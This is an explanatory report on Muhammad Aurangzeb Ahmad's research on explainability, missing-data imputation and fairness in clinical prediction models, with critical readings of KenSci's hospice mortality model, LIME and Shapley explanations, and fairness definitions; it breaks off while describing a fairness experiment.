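# Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad's work on fairness and explainability in healthcare machine learning

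## Who Ahmad is and the hospital models behind his work

Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who works on machine learning in healthcare, where software uses patterns in past patients' records to make predictions about new patients. Most of his healthcare papers and tutorials are about when a clinical model must explain its predictions, or what it means for such a model to be fair. He and his colleagues at KenSci, a Seattle company, came to these questions while building prediction models for hospitals. In 2025 he took up the same questions in an ethics paper on AI surrogates, systems meant to infer what an incapacitated patient would have chosen.

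### Career, co-authors and KenSci

Ahmad finished his doctorate at the University of Minnesota in 2011 under the computer scientist Jaideep Srivastava. There he modelled how people behave in video games, according to the University of Minnesota's *CS&E Alum Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad Featured in Discover Magazine and PBS Documentary* (2025). When GeekWire profiled him, he was a senior data scientist at the retailer Groupon and had also worked in game analytics, neuroprosthetics and health informatics. He told the outlet that many people wrongly think simpler models are better, and that the complicated model is often "far more accurate". He has to reckon with that view in his later work on explanation, because complicated models are also the hardest to explain.

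Ahmad was publishing from KenSci by 2018 and was still a research scientist there in 2021. While there, he also held affiliate posts in computer science at the University of Washington's Tacoma and Bothell campuses. More recently he has done research at Harborview Medical Center, the university's hospital in Seattle. The university's page *Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad* lists chronic critical illness and responsible AI among his subjects. He has also built a chatbot from his late father's letters, texts and recordings, so that his children could have some sense of their grandfather. He made the first version in 2016, nine years before he wrote about machines that would speak for dying patients.

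Three colleagues appear repeatedly on Ahmad's papers and tutorials. Carly Eckert is a physician and epidemiologist who earned her medical degree in 2009 and a doctorate from the University of Washington in 2023, according to Duke University's *Carly Eckert*. Vikas Kumar, a data scientist at KenSci, wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Minnesota on recommendation systems. Ankur Teredesai, a professor at the University of Washington's Tacoma campus, co-founded KenSci and now runs CueZen, a company that personalises health recommendations, according to the university's *Prof Ankur Teredesai*.

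Teredesai and Samir Manjure, a former Microsoft executive, started KenSci in 2015 to predict clinical, financial and operational risks for hospitals and insurers. The company raised $30 million. In June 2021 Tegria, a services company spun out of the hospital group Providence, bought KenSci and kept its team of about 50, but both founders left (GeekWire, *Providence spinout Tegria acquires Seattle healthcare AI startup KenSci*). The investment firm Altaris completed its purchase of Tegria from Providence on 2 January 2026 (Tegria, 2026).

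KenSci sold the kind of models that Ahmad and his co-authors wrote about. Working there gave them access that many academic researchers lack, both to hospital data and to the clinicians who would use the models' scores. It also gave them a commercial interest in hospitals trusting and buying such models, which matters when weighing their results.

### From patient records to a risk score

A hospital risk model uses records that staff made for other purposes. Electronic medical records hold what clinicians entered while treating patients, and claims files hold the bills. Engineers turn each patient's records into a row of numbers called features, such as age, length of stay, total cost, and how many times the patient had a given procedure. They pair each past patient's row with what happened next, such as death or a return to hospital, and a learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts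 the outcome from the features. The rule then gives each new patient a score, and the software flags everyone who scores above a threshold the hospital sets.

The score has no effect until somebody acts on it. In their August 2018 article *Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Ahmad, Eckert and colleagues give the example of a patient whose readmission risk is 62, labelled high, with low albumin (a blood protein), a fast heart rate in the emergency department and a history of heart failure as the top factors. The model gives a doctor no grounds for concluding that raising the albumin will lower the risk, because it captures only that low albumin and readmission tend to occur together. Acting on one score can also make another outcome worse. Ahmad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Software as a Medical Device* that a hospital that uses predicted length of stay to send patients home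 sooner may see more of them come back.

An interpretable model's own structure shows why it predicts what it does. One example is a small decision tree, which sorts patients by a short series of yes-or-no questions. With a black-box model, a person cannot readily follow how the inputs lead to the prediction. Neural networks are the most familiar example, but a model that adds up hundreds of small decision trees is just as hard to trace.

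Three performance measures matter in this report. Recall is the share of deaths that the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged patients who died. Both depend on the threshold the hospital sets for flagging patients. AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who lived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the outcome is rare, a model can have a respectable AUC and still raise mostly false alarms.

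All of these are averages over everyone scored, and an average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. The usual check is to compare performance across protected features, which are attributes such as race, sex or age on which unequal treatment is restricted by law or considered wrong. In the 2021 tutorial, Ahmad and colleagues describe the conflict as one between a clinician, who may want the best overall performance, and a patient from a minority group, who wants to know how likely the model is to score them wrongly.

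### Predicting death six to twelve months ahead

*Death versus Data Science* (Ahmad, Eckert and colleagues, 2018), the earliest of the joint papers on clinical prediction covered here, describes work meant to help doctors refer patients to hospice sooner. Hospice offers people near death comfort rather than a cure, and in the United States a clinician must first estimate that the patient has less than six months to live. Clinicians estimate this poorly. In one study cited in the paper, physicians overestimated the survival of hospice patients fivefold. The median hospice stay in 2016 was 23 days, while hospice clinicians reportedly consider 80 to 90 days best. The team therefore chose to predict death between six and twelve months after the prediction, which leaves time for the several conversations that planning often takes.

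The data came from two large, unnamed hospital systems in the Pacific Northwest. System A supplied medical records for 4,888 patients with a history of heart failure, and System B supplied claims for 48,365 patients with any kind of illness. Each set covered less than two years. The features included demographics, length of stay and costs, plus counts of other illnesses at System B. System A's data also included more than a thousand procedure codes, which the team reweighted with a method from text search that gives less weight to codes found in most records.

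They tried eight kinds of model, including a single decision tree and support vector machines, but report results only for the best, extreme gradient boosting. This method produces a black-box model by building many small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

As a baseline for how well hospitals already predict death, the team treated enrolment in hospice as the hospital's own prediction. The prediction counted as correct if the patient died within six months of enrolling and as a false alarm if the patient lived longer. A death without enrolment counted as a miss. System A had no such baseline for predictions months ahead, so the team tested the model there over four successive monthly windows.

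| | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System B, hospice baseline | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| System B, model | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| System A, model, month 1 | 0.853 | 0.371 | 0.054 | 0.706 |
| System A, model, month 2 | 0.894 | 0.312 | 0.119 | 0.705 |
| System A, model, month 3 | 0.871 | 0.459 | 0.096 | 0.766 |
| System A, model, month 4 | 0.914 | 0.616 | 0.162 | 0.879 |

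The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. Together, the System B numbers imply that only about 22 of every 1,000 patients died in the window, so predicting survival for every patient would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual model would flag about 100 of those 1,000 patients, of whom 9 would die in the window and 91 would not, and it would miss another 13 deaths.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the low precision and reply that practitioners in this area usually look at AUC and recall. A few months later, four of the same authors, including Ahmad, took a different position in an August 2018 article, which used hospice referral as its example of a task where physicians may prefer to optimise for precision. Ten flags for every death correctly predicted may be acceptable if a flag only prompts a doctor to ask a sick patient about their wishes, but that error rate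 would be hard to defend if the flag were grounds for a hospice referral.

The comparison with the baseline also has problems. The authors call the difference in AUC statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.0957 misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. That a gap of 0.08 missed the cut-off suggests that the test set included few deaths, though the authors do not give the number. The baseline's precision of 0.07 is also odd. It would mean that 93 of every 100 people who entered hospice at System B were still alive six months later, yet the paper cites research in which only about one hospice patient in five leaves alive. The authors do not explain the discrepancy, and "better than current practice" is a weak claim until someone does.

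At System A, the model improved considerably by month 4. But the published rates imply at most 100 to 200 deaths in each test window, and without margins of error it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to chance. The authors judge the results in all four months to be as good as or better than earlier published results. However, the AUCs for months 1 and 2 fall below the range of 0.75 to 0.83 in their own literature survey, although the earlier studies covered different patients and mostly different time spans.

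The timing of the training data also raises some doubt, because for patients who died, the data came from the six months before death. Records from the last weeks of life tend to look very different from records a year earlier, and the authors do not explain how they reconciled these data with a prediction window that opens six months ahead.

### What the clinicians saw

KenSci delivered the scores through a web app, where clinicians could view a group of patients or one patient's risk profile. Because the model was a black box, the team added post-hoc explanations, which a second method produces after the model has made a prediction. They used LIME, which makes small changes to one patient's data, records how the model's score changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Clinicians saw the main factors as bars, with wider and darker bars for the more important ones.

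The team first used regression to cut the 500 features to 20, because a chart of all 500 would have been unreadable. No factor outside those 20 could appear in an explanation. They also displayed R², a measure of fit that is close to 1 when the simple model closely matches the black box near that patient. They intended clinicians who saw a poor fit to rely on their own experience instead. Of the three cases they print, one has a risk score of 0.994 and an R² of 1.00, and another has a risk score of 0.580 and an R² of 0.57.

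The team showed the explanations to clinicians and asked whether they made sense. They did when R² was at least 0.65, but not when it was lower. The team calls this check informal and doesn't report how many clinicians took part or how many cases they saw. The check also tests only whether the explanations are plausible. A long list of cardiac procedures will seem to a cardiologist like a sensible reason for a high score in a heart-failure patient, whether or not the score is right.

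The study contains no evidence that clinicians changed their decisions, that hospice referrals came earlier, or that anyone had a better death. Ahmad and colleagues say that a rigorous assessment would require using the system in practice, and they planned to report on its use after at least six months. They give no results by race, sex or age, although both models used demographic features. Prospective testing was feasible in this field. Duke University's list of Eckert's publications includes a 2019 readmission model that she and her co-authors validated on new patients in a large military hospital.

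### The tutorials

The group began teaching explainability the same year. Ahmad, Teredesai and Eckert (2018) presented *Interpretable machine learning in healthcare* at ICHI, a healthcare informatics conference. With Kumar, they taught the subject again as *Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2018) at KDD, a leading data-mining conference, in London on 19 August. That tutorial also ran at ACM BCB, a bioinformatics conference, in 2018. Ahmad, Patel and colleagues (2020) then presented *Fairness in Machine Learning for Healthcare* at KDD in August 2020, and Teredesai, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) presented *Fairness in Healthcare AI* at ICHI in August 2021. That same month, two months after Tegria bought KenSci, Ahmad, Overman and colleagues (2021) gave a KDD tutorial on software as a medical device. They argued that meeting the recommendations of regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration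 is necessary but not enough, partly because the rules often require fairness without specifying what it means for a particular use.

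## When a clinical model should explain itself, and how missing data can mislead

Ahmad and three others who worked on the mortality model argued in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (August 2018) that hospitals do not need a reason for every prediction. The need grows with the clinical risk or, as they also put it, with how "close" the algorithm is to the patient.

Their scale starts at the low end with a forecast of emergency department arrivals over the next few hours. A nursing supervisor uses it to plan staffing and mostly wants it to be accurate. Predicting the length of a hospital stay ranks higher, since an explanation may help and a hospital might accept a slightly less accurate model to get one. Mortality prediction is near the top because the score may drive decisions about critical care.

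The right explanation also depends on who reads it. A discharge planner and a physician may look at the same readmission score, but the planner deals with the patient's housing, unreliable transport or lack of a primary care doctor, while the physician is more likely to look at cardiac risk and a history of not taking medication. Ahmad and colleagues would therefore give them different explanations. That makes sense for staff with little time, but showing readers the factors they can act on also encourages them to think that acting on those factors will lower the risk, a drawback the authors do not discuss.

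They warn against that inference elsewhere in the article, using the example of the readmission score of 62 and the low albumin described earlier. They also ask whether a clinician will trust the score simply because she recognises the facts listed under it. That trust would not be justified either, because the facts can be true of the patient even when the score is wrong. At most, the listed factors suggest what a formal study of causes might look at.

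The KDD tutorial that Ahmad and colleagues taught the same month covered similar topics, including how to choose an interpretable algorithm for a particular healthcare problem.

### The asthma rule

The article's main example of a dangerous model comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The models learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide admissions would have sent home the patients who most needed that care.

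Ahmad and colleagues write that a neural network was the best classifier and that regression models revealed the problem. Their source, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), gives a slightly different account. A system that learned if-then rules exposed the pattern, and logistic regression learned it too. Nobody saw it in the neural network, but the researchers inferred that the network must have learned it because the rule learner had.

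The researchers knew how to fix the asthma problem, for instance by removing asthma as a feature, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have scored pregnant women as low risk because they had also received aggressive treatment.

The pneumonia example also weakens the case for Ahmad and colleagues' view that a model with an outstanding record may not need to provide explanations. They cite a deep learning system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. But the pneumonia network had an outstanding record too. Patients with asthma survived in the test data as well as in the training data, so learning the dangerous pattern improved the model's measured accuracy. The exception is easier to defend for retinal photographs, where the disease is already visible and later treatment cannot change the right answer.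 It is much harder to defend for mortality or readmission, which depend partly on what the hospital did.

The article concedes that explanation is only one way to hold a model accountable. Some models may be too complex for people to understand, and it may be better to audit their outputs for fairness and bias. An audit can compare error rates between groups, which a list of factors for one patient cannot do. But an audit against the hospital's records would probably have passed the asthma rule, since the low predictions for those patients matched what had happened to them.

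### How LIME and Shapley values work

LIME, the method behind KenSci's bar charts, fits a simple model to the black box's scores for many altered copies of one patient's record. The fit gives more weight to copies that are closer to the real record, and the simple model's coefficients serve as the explanation. A large coefficient for albumin means that the black box's score changes a lot with albumin for patients much like this one.

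Shapley values, another post-hoc method, come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. In an invented example, a model with only two features, albumin and heart failure, predicts a readmission risk of 20 when it has no information about the patient. Albumin alone raises the risk to 35, heart failure alone raises it to 40, and the two together raise it to 62. Albumin adds 15 points if it comes first and 22 if it comes after heart failure, so its Shapley value is the average, 18.5. The same calculation gives heart failure 23.5. The two values add up to 42, the full difference between 20 and 62.

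For a model with *p* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *P* is the full set of features, *S* is any set that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the prediction from the features in *S* alone. The fraction gives equal weight to every order in which the features could arrive. Twenty features already produce more than a million sets, so software usually has to take shortcuts. Ahmad and colleagues note that the calculation becomes very expensive with hundreds of features, and that LIME is slow at scale because it needs a new local model for every patient.

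Their more serious doubt is whether such explanations are true, since LIME's output may not correspond to how the predictive model works. They compare these explanations to the ones people give for their own decisions after the fact, and consider them acceptable where an occasional false positive does little harm. They also report scepticism about using post-hoc methods for critical decisions, and recommend more work on models that are interpretable from the start. Their own mortality model fits poorly with this advice, because it paired a black box with LIME in the kind of case where they say explanations must meet the strictest standard.

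It is also unclear how to choose between two methods that explain the same prediction differently. The authors propose preferring explanations that agree with one another and with medical knowledge, though they recognize that this could rule out a discovery. In the pneumonia project, the rule learner and the regression agreed about asthma, so checking for agreement would not have revealed the error, which was caught using medical knowledge.

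### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes much further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, the user cannot tell which 10% it gets wrong.

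Even an explanation model that closely matches the original model's predictions can mislead. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well using race, and would then "explain" them by a feature the original never used. KenSci's practice of showing clinicians how well LIME fitted each case only partly answers this objection. A good fit means that the two models give similar scores for cases close to that patient's, but they may still reach those scores in different ways.

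Rudin also rejects the idea that hospitals must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model, at least when the data are tables of meaningful features. Ahmad and colleagues accept that this trade-off has existed historically. They mention newer models meant to avoid it, but say their value is unproven because they have rarely been used in healthcare.

Caruana and colleagues had already tested a model called GA2M, which adds up one curve for each feature and a limited number of terms for pairs of features, so that a reader can plot every part. On 14,199 pneumonia patients it reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for a boosting method. For hospital readmission, with about 100,000 patients in the test set, it tied with boosting at 0.783. KenSci's mortality data were of the same general kind, but the team published no results for its simpler models, so nobody can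 tell how much accuracy an interpretable model would have lost.

Rudin later proposed that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, no one should deploy a black box without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, concludes that this requirement would almost entirely rule out black boxes for these decisions.

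The argument against post-hoc explanation is strong, but interpretable models can be too large to show in full. The GA2M for readmission has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues could print only the top six for each of three patients, and they say that six terms don't fully explain a prediction. Unlike LIME's approximations, each term is an exact part of the model's calculation, but a busy clinician would still see a short list of factors and could mistake them for causes. Caruana and colleagues also warn against this mistake, and note that adding a correlated feature to the model can change another feature's curve.

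### A test result that nobody measured

All of this assumes that the values in the explanation were measured, but Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai (2019) point out in *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models* that in hospitals they often were not. Doctors order only the tests they think a patient needs, so most laboratory values are missing for most patients. Engineers commonly fill the gaps with estimates, a practice called imputation, because many learning algorithms need complete data and because doing so usually improves predictions. The estimates can then appear in an explanation looking just like measurements.

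In their sample explanation of a length-of-stay prediction, LIME ranks an albumin level of 2.4 as the third most important factor, but nobody had tested the patient's albumin. A clinician who checks the chart will find no such result and may stop trusting the system. The fifth factor, a systolic blood pressure of 90, is also an estimate, though the paper does not discuss it. Two of the five factors were therefore estimates, and both looked like signs of a sick patient.

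A clinician who does not check the chart may be more likely to make a mistake. The paper's example is troponin, a protein that doctors measure when they suspect a heart attack. Suppose the software attributes a low risk of readmission to low troponin, but the lab never ran the test. The physician may assume that somebody has already ruled out a heart attack. Imputation can also err in the other direction. Hospitals have troponin results mainly for people with suspected heart trouble, so an estimate based on those people makes little sense for a 20-year-old with appendicitis.

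Ahmad and his coauthors then measured how much avoiding invented values would worsen predictions. They compared four ways of handling missing data when predicting length of stay, using records from 76,000 patients of a hospital system in the Midwestern United States.

| Treatment of missing values | Mean absolute error, days | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Use only variables with no gaps | 4.09 | 213.07 |
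| Fill gaps with MICE | 2.08 | 13.29 |
| Replace values with present-or-absent indicators | 2.46 | 18.05 |
| Fill gaps with averages | 2.40 | 17.80 |

MICE, or multiple imputation by chained equations, starts with a rough guess for every missing value. It then takes one incomplete variable at a time and replaces its guesses with predictions based on the other variables. It cycles through the variables until the estimates settle, and produces several completed versions of the data to reflect uncertainty about the missing values.

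The indicators discard the test results and record only whether the patient had each test (1) or not (0), which is informative because a doctor had some reason to order it. An explanation built on them can truthfully include the fact that the patient had no troponin test. In this experiment, the indicator model's average error was 0.38 days, or about nine hours, higher than with MICE. Ahmad and colleagues think the model may still be good enough for use in practice, which seems reasonable for planning beds. But the gap is larger in squared error, which penalises big misses more heavily and was about 36% higher.

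The experiment has several limits. The team dropped every variable with more than half its values missing, which excluded the tests for which invented results would be most common. They did not try the obvious compromise of keeping real test results and adding a flag for missing ones. A missing-data indicator also reflects doctors' habits as much as patients' health, so its meaning would change if a hospital started testing everyone's albumin. The table reports only the accuracy of predictions. The team did not score the explanations or show them to any clinicians, so the loss of trust and the missed heart attack are plausible scenarios rather than findings.

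The paper's advice about the causes of missing data also needs a correction. Some gaps occur by chance, some can be predicted from other recorded values, and some depend on the missing value itself. Ahmad and colleagues note that people often use MICE for the third kind, and they admit that the resulting explanations could be wrong. But MICE estimates missing values from recorded ones, so it is best suited to the second kind. If a doctor skips a test because the patient looks well, and nobody writes that down, MICE cannot recover the reason.

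In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023), Chen, Tan and colleagues, including Rudin and Caruana, found this kind of error in real intensive-care records. It involved the P/F ratio, which shows how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors had not measured the ratio for 60% of patients, mostly because those patients were breathing well, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, about 323. The model then learned that a ratio of 323 meant low risk, although patients who really had that ratio were in some danger. More sophisticated imputation also produced values that were too low, and spread the error over a wider range of patients. The researchers could see these problems because they used an interpretable model and plotted its curve for the ratio.

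Another option is to leave the gaps unfilled and use XGBoost, the usual software for extreme gradient boosting, which learns a default branch for missing values at each split in its trees. Ahmad and colleagues warned that its predictions and explanations would get worse if the pattern of missing values changed after training. In *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report that leaving the gaps unfilled can itself distort explanations. They deleted between 20% and 80% of the values in four public datasets and measured how much the Shapley values differed from those for the complete data. XGBoost without imputation produced the largest differences in nearly every test. On a California housing dataset with 20% of values missing, its error was 0.354, against 0.077 for MICE.

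That comparison is hard to interpret because XGBoost differed from the reference in model type as well as in how it handled missing values. The reference was a linear regression on the complete data, and the imputed data also went into linear regressions. On the housing data, XGBoost's error hardly changed as more values went missing (0.346 at 80%), which suggests that model type explains much of the difference. On a diabetes dataset, however, its error rose from 0.063 to 0.224, so missing values probably caused some of the error there. Vo and colleagues also deleted values at random, whereas doctors do not leave values out at random. Their most useful result for hospitals is that the imputation method with the best predictions often did not give the most faithful Shapley values. The prediction errors in the 2019 paper, measured in days, therefore cannot show which of its four models would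 have produced the best explanations.

### Do explanations help clinicians?

In 2019, Ahmad and colleagues recommended that software tell users when an explanation contains imputed values, but they doubted that a disclaimer would be enough, because people tend to defer to automated advice. Later experiments with clinicians give some support to that doubt. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

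Individual experiments suggest that explanations help clinicians only slightly, if at all. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image regions that influenced the AI raised this to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant. In a study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians reviewed the records of 40 patients. Their decisions again improved only slightly, and the difference was not significant, though a study with eight participants could easily have missed a modest effect.

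Average performance may also be the wrong thing to measure, since an explanation is most valuable when the model is wrong. The scoping review found some studies in which clinicians rightly lost trust in the AI after it explained incorrect advice. But *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the opposite effect, the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust bad advice. An explanation that cites a troponin result nobody measured could have this effect. None of these experiments tested KenSci's bar charts, and maps of brain scans are a rather different kind of explanation. Still, the evidence does not support assuming that showing clinicians the reasons for a score will improve their decisions.

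### What European law requires

The 2018 article also gives hospitals a legal reason to explain their models. Ahmad and colleagues write that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that use patient data for predictions to provide explanations on demand, and that failing to do so could bring large penalties. They cite a paper on using machine learning to assess privacy policies, which is weak support for a legal claim. At the time, legal scholars disagreed about whether the regulation contained a right to explanation.

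The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that disagreement on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too low. The court held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, in terms the person can understand. Providing a mathematical formula is not enough, and operators must explain even complicated systems.

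This right is narrower than the one in the 2018 article. It covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and PHG Foundation's *A right to explanation* (2024) notes that not all machine learning in healthcare meets those conditions. A readmission score that a physician weighs alongside other evidence probably does not. But the boundary is uncertain. In December 2023 the same court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. A hospital whose staff nearly always follow the software's flag might therefore come under the rule, although both cases concerned credit.

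Where the right does apply, LIME may not satisfy it, because the court wants an account of the procedure actually used and LIME describes a second, simpler model. But the court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. A hospital could do that without a second model by running the black box again on altered data.

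## What makes a clinical model fair, in the tutorials and in an experiment

The 2018 article suggested auditing some models for fairness instead of explaining them. But an audit has to compare some measure between groups of patients, and people disagree about which one to use. Ahmad and his colleagues addressed the question in tutorials at KDD in 2020 and ICHI in 2021, and tested some common remedies for unfairness in an experiment on public data.

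### How bias gets in

In the 2020 tutorial, Ahmad and colleagues trace bias to the data, the algorithm and the delivery of care. Medical records reflect people's dealings with the health system as well as their health. A diabetes code carries the date of diagnosis, which may be long after the disease began. As a result, people who rarely see a doctor look healthier in the records than they are. Filling in missing values (imputation) can add to the problem if doctors order fewer tests for one group.

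Algorithms contribute to bias because models are usually trained to maximize average accuracy, which depends mostly on the majority. Bias in delivery can arise even when the prediction is sound. The tutorial mentions studies in which clinicians were less likely to believe Black women who reported pain, and an unbiased score does little to help a patient whose doctor discounts what she says.

The slides give a well-known example from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which an algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care predicted their costs instead. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients were sicker at any given score. *A tutorial on fairness in machine learning in healthcare* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reduced the number of Black patients selected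 for extra care by more than half. An audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs could have missed the problem, because the predictions might have been accurate for both races. KenSci's mortality models also used costs, but as an input, which is less dangerous than predicting them.

Predictions also change later data. If a hospital gives extra nursing to patients flagged as likely to be readmitted and fewer of them return, the next model may learn that such patients are low risk, much as the pneumonia models did with asthma. In the 2021 tutorial, Teredesai and colleagues cite research in which imposing common fairness criteria left disadvantaged groups worse off over time than imposing none. They add that similar simulations for healthcare are lacking.

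For these reasons, the 2020 tutorial rejects purely algorithmic remedies and recommends looking at the whole system of care. That seems right, since adjusting a model cannot make a clinician take a patient's pain seriously. But engineers still have to decide what to measure.

### One model, three verdicts

According to the tutorial slides, what makes a clinical model fair depends on who is asking. A physician wants to know how many of the patients labelled high risk are in fact high risk. A patient wants to know the chance of being wrongly labelled low risk, and society wants to know whether the risks are balanced across protected groups.

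Answers to the question of what makes a clinical model fair can differ widely. Suppose a model screens two groups of 100 people for a disease, and in both groups it flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 50 | 20 |
| Sick and flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Well but flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Total flagged | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 80% | 50% |

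The patient has no complaint about unequal treatment, because the model has a 20% chance of missing a sick person in either group. The physician finds that a flagged person is much less likely to be sick in group B. Anyone who expects the two groups to receive the same amount of follow-up care will object that the model flags 50 people in one and 32 in the other.

Each of these views has a formal definition. Let *A* be the group, *Y* the true outcome (1 for sick) and *C* the model's prediction (1 for flagged).

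- **Demographic parity** requires the model to flag the same share of each group, so *P(C = 1 | A)* must not depend on *A*. The example fails, with 50% against 32%.
- **Equalized odds** requires equal rates of flagging among the sick and equal rates among the well, so *P(C = 1 | Y, A)* must not depend on *A*. The example passes. A weaker version, equal opportunity, looks only at the sick.
- **Predictive parity** requires a prediction to mean the same thing in each group, so *P(Y = 1 | C, A)* must not depend on *A*. The example fails, with 80% against 50% among flagged people.

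Two further definitions concern individuals. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar patients similarly. The predictions for two patients may differ by no more than the patients themselves do, or formally, *D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)*. It is hard to choose *d*, the measure of how different two patients are. Christine Allen, a KenSci colleague who worked on both tutorials, asks in *Healthcare-specific tools for bias analysis* whether all cardiac arrest survivors who had an echocardiogram should get the same predicted time in intensive care.

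Counterfactual fairness requires that a patient's prediction would have been the same if the patient had belonged to another group. The comparison has to account for everything that group membership affects. In an example from Gao and colleagues, race affects access to healthcare, which affects the recorded diagnoses, which affect the predicted length of stay. Changing only the race entry would be too easy a test, because any model that doesn't use race as an input would pass it. But a full test needs a causal diagram, and according to the tutorials, people will rarely agree on one.

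### Why the definitions conflict

The conflict in the example comes from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that is sick, *t* the share of sick people the model flags, and *f* the share of well people it flags. Then

$$\text{share flagged} = tp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{share of flagged who are sick} = \frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

Equalized odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs, the share of people flagged must also differ, unless *t* equals *f* and the flags don't distinguish sick people from well people. The share of flagged people who are sick must differ too, unless the model never flags a well person or never flags a sick one. Demographic parity and predictive parity also conflict. If the model flags the same share of each group, and flagged people are equally likely to be sick in both groups, as are unflagged people, then *p* must be the same in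 both groups.

The 2020 slides call this the impossibility theorem of fairness and credit it to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, but their 2012 economics paper is about fairness and attitudes to risk. The proofs for classifiers are in Kleinberg and colleagues' *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) and Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, first posted the same year. The 2021 slides cite both.

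Chouldechova's argument is essentially the second formula above, while Kleinberg and colleagues work with scores instead of yes-or-no flags. They show that unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of illness, scores cannot meet two conditions at once. The first is calibration in each group, so that, for example, 30% of people with a score of 0.3 are sick. The second is that sick people have the same average score in both groups, and so do well people. The tutorials state the theorem in one line and leave out the exceptions, which makes the conflict sound more absolute than it is.

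In medicine, though, rates of illness often differ. Gao and colleagues predicted death within 28 days for 1,776 intensive-care patients, of whom about 19% of the women and 14% of the men died. The model was about equally accurate for women (87%) and men (88%), but it missed 62% of the deaths among men and only 38% among women. Among the patients it flagged, the death rates were similar, at 62% for women and 66% for men. The margin of error on that last comparison runs from 21 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so there could be a large gap even on this measure, where the model seemed fair.

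The tutorials give little guidance on choosing a definition of fairness. Teredesai and colleagues recommend demographic parity for correcting historical bias, equalized odds when accuracy should be equally high in every group, and predictive parity when balance between groups matters less. Gao and colleagues offer more useful guidance, noting that medicine rarely uses demographic parity because diseases are more common in some groups. They suggest comparing error rates among the sick when the concern is missed diagnoses, and using predictive parity for allocating intensive-care beds.

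A hospital also has to ask whether being flagged helps or harms the patient. Allen's template for weighing errors counts a false positive as a waste of community resources. That suits a programme that offers extra help, but not a hospice referral, where the wrongly flagged patient may be harmed, or a recommended DNR order.

### The experiment

In *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*, Yuan, Kumar, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) tested several ways of making models fairer. They used classification parity, which requires a chosen measure of performance to differ by less than a small amount, *ξ*, between any two groups defined by a protected feature. They do not give *ξ* a value. The conflict described above also remains, because someone still has to choose between measures such as recall and precision.

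The team used three public datasets. The largest, from the intensive-care database MIMIC, had 46,630 rows, and the task was to predict length of stay. The others were a thyroid dataset with 3,772 rows and a diabetes dataset of 768 Pima women. The team trained logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and XGBoost on these datasets and compared results by sex, age and race.

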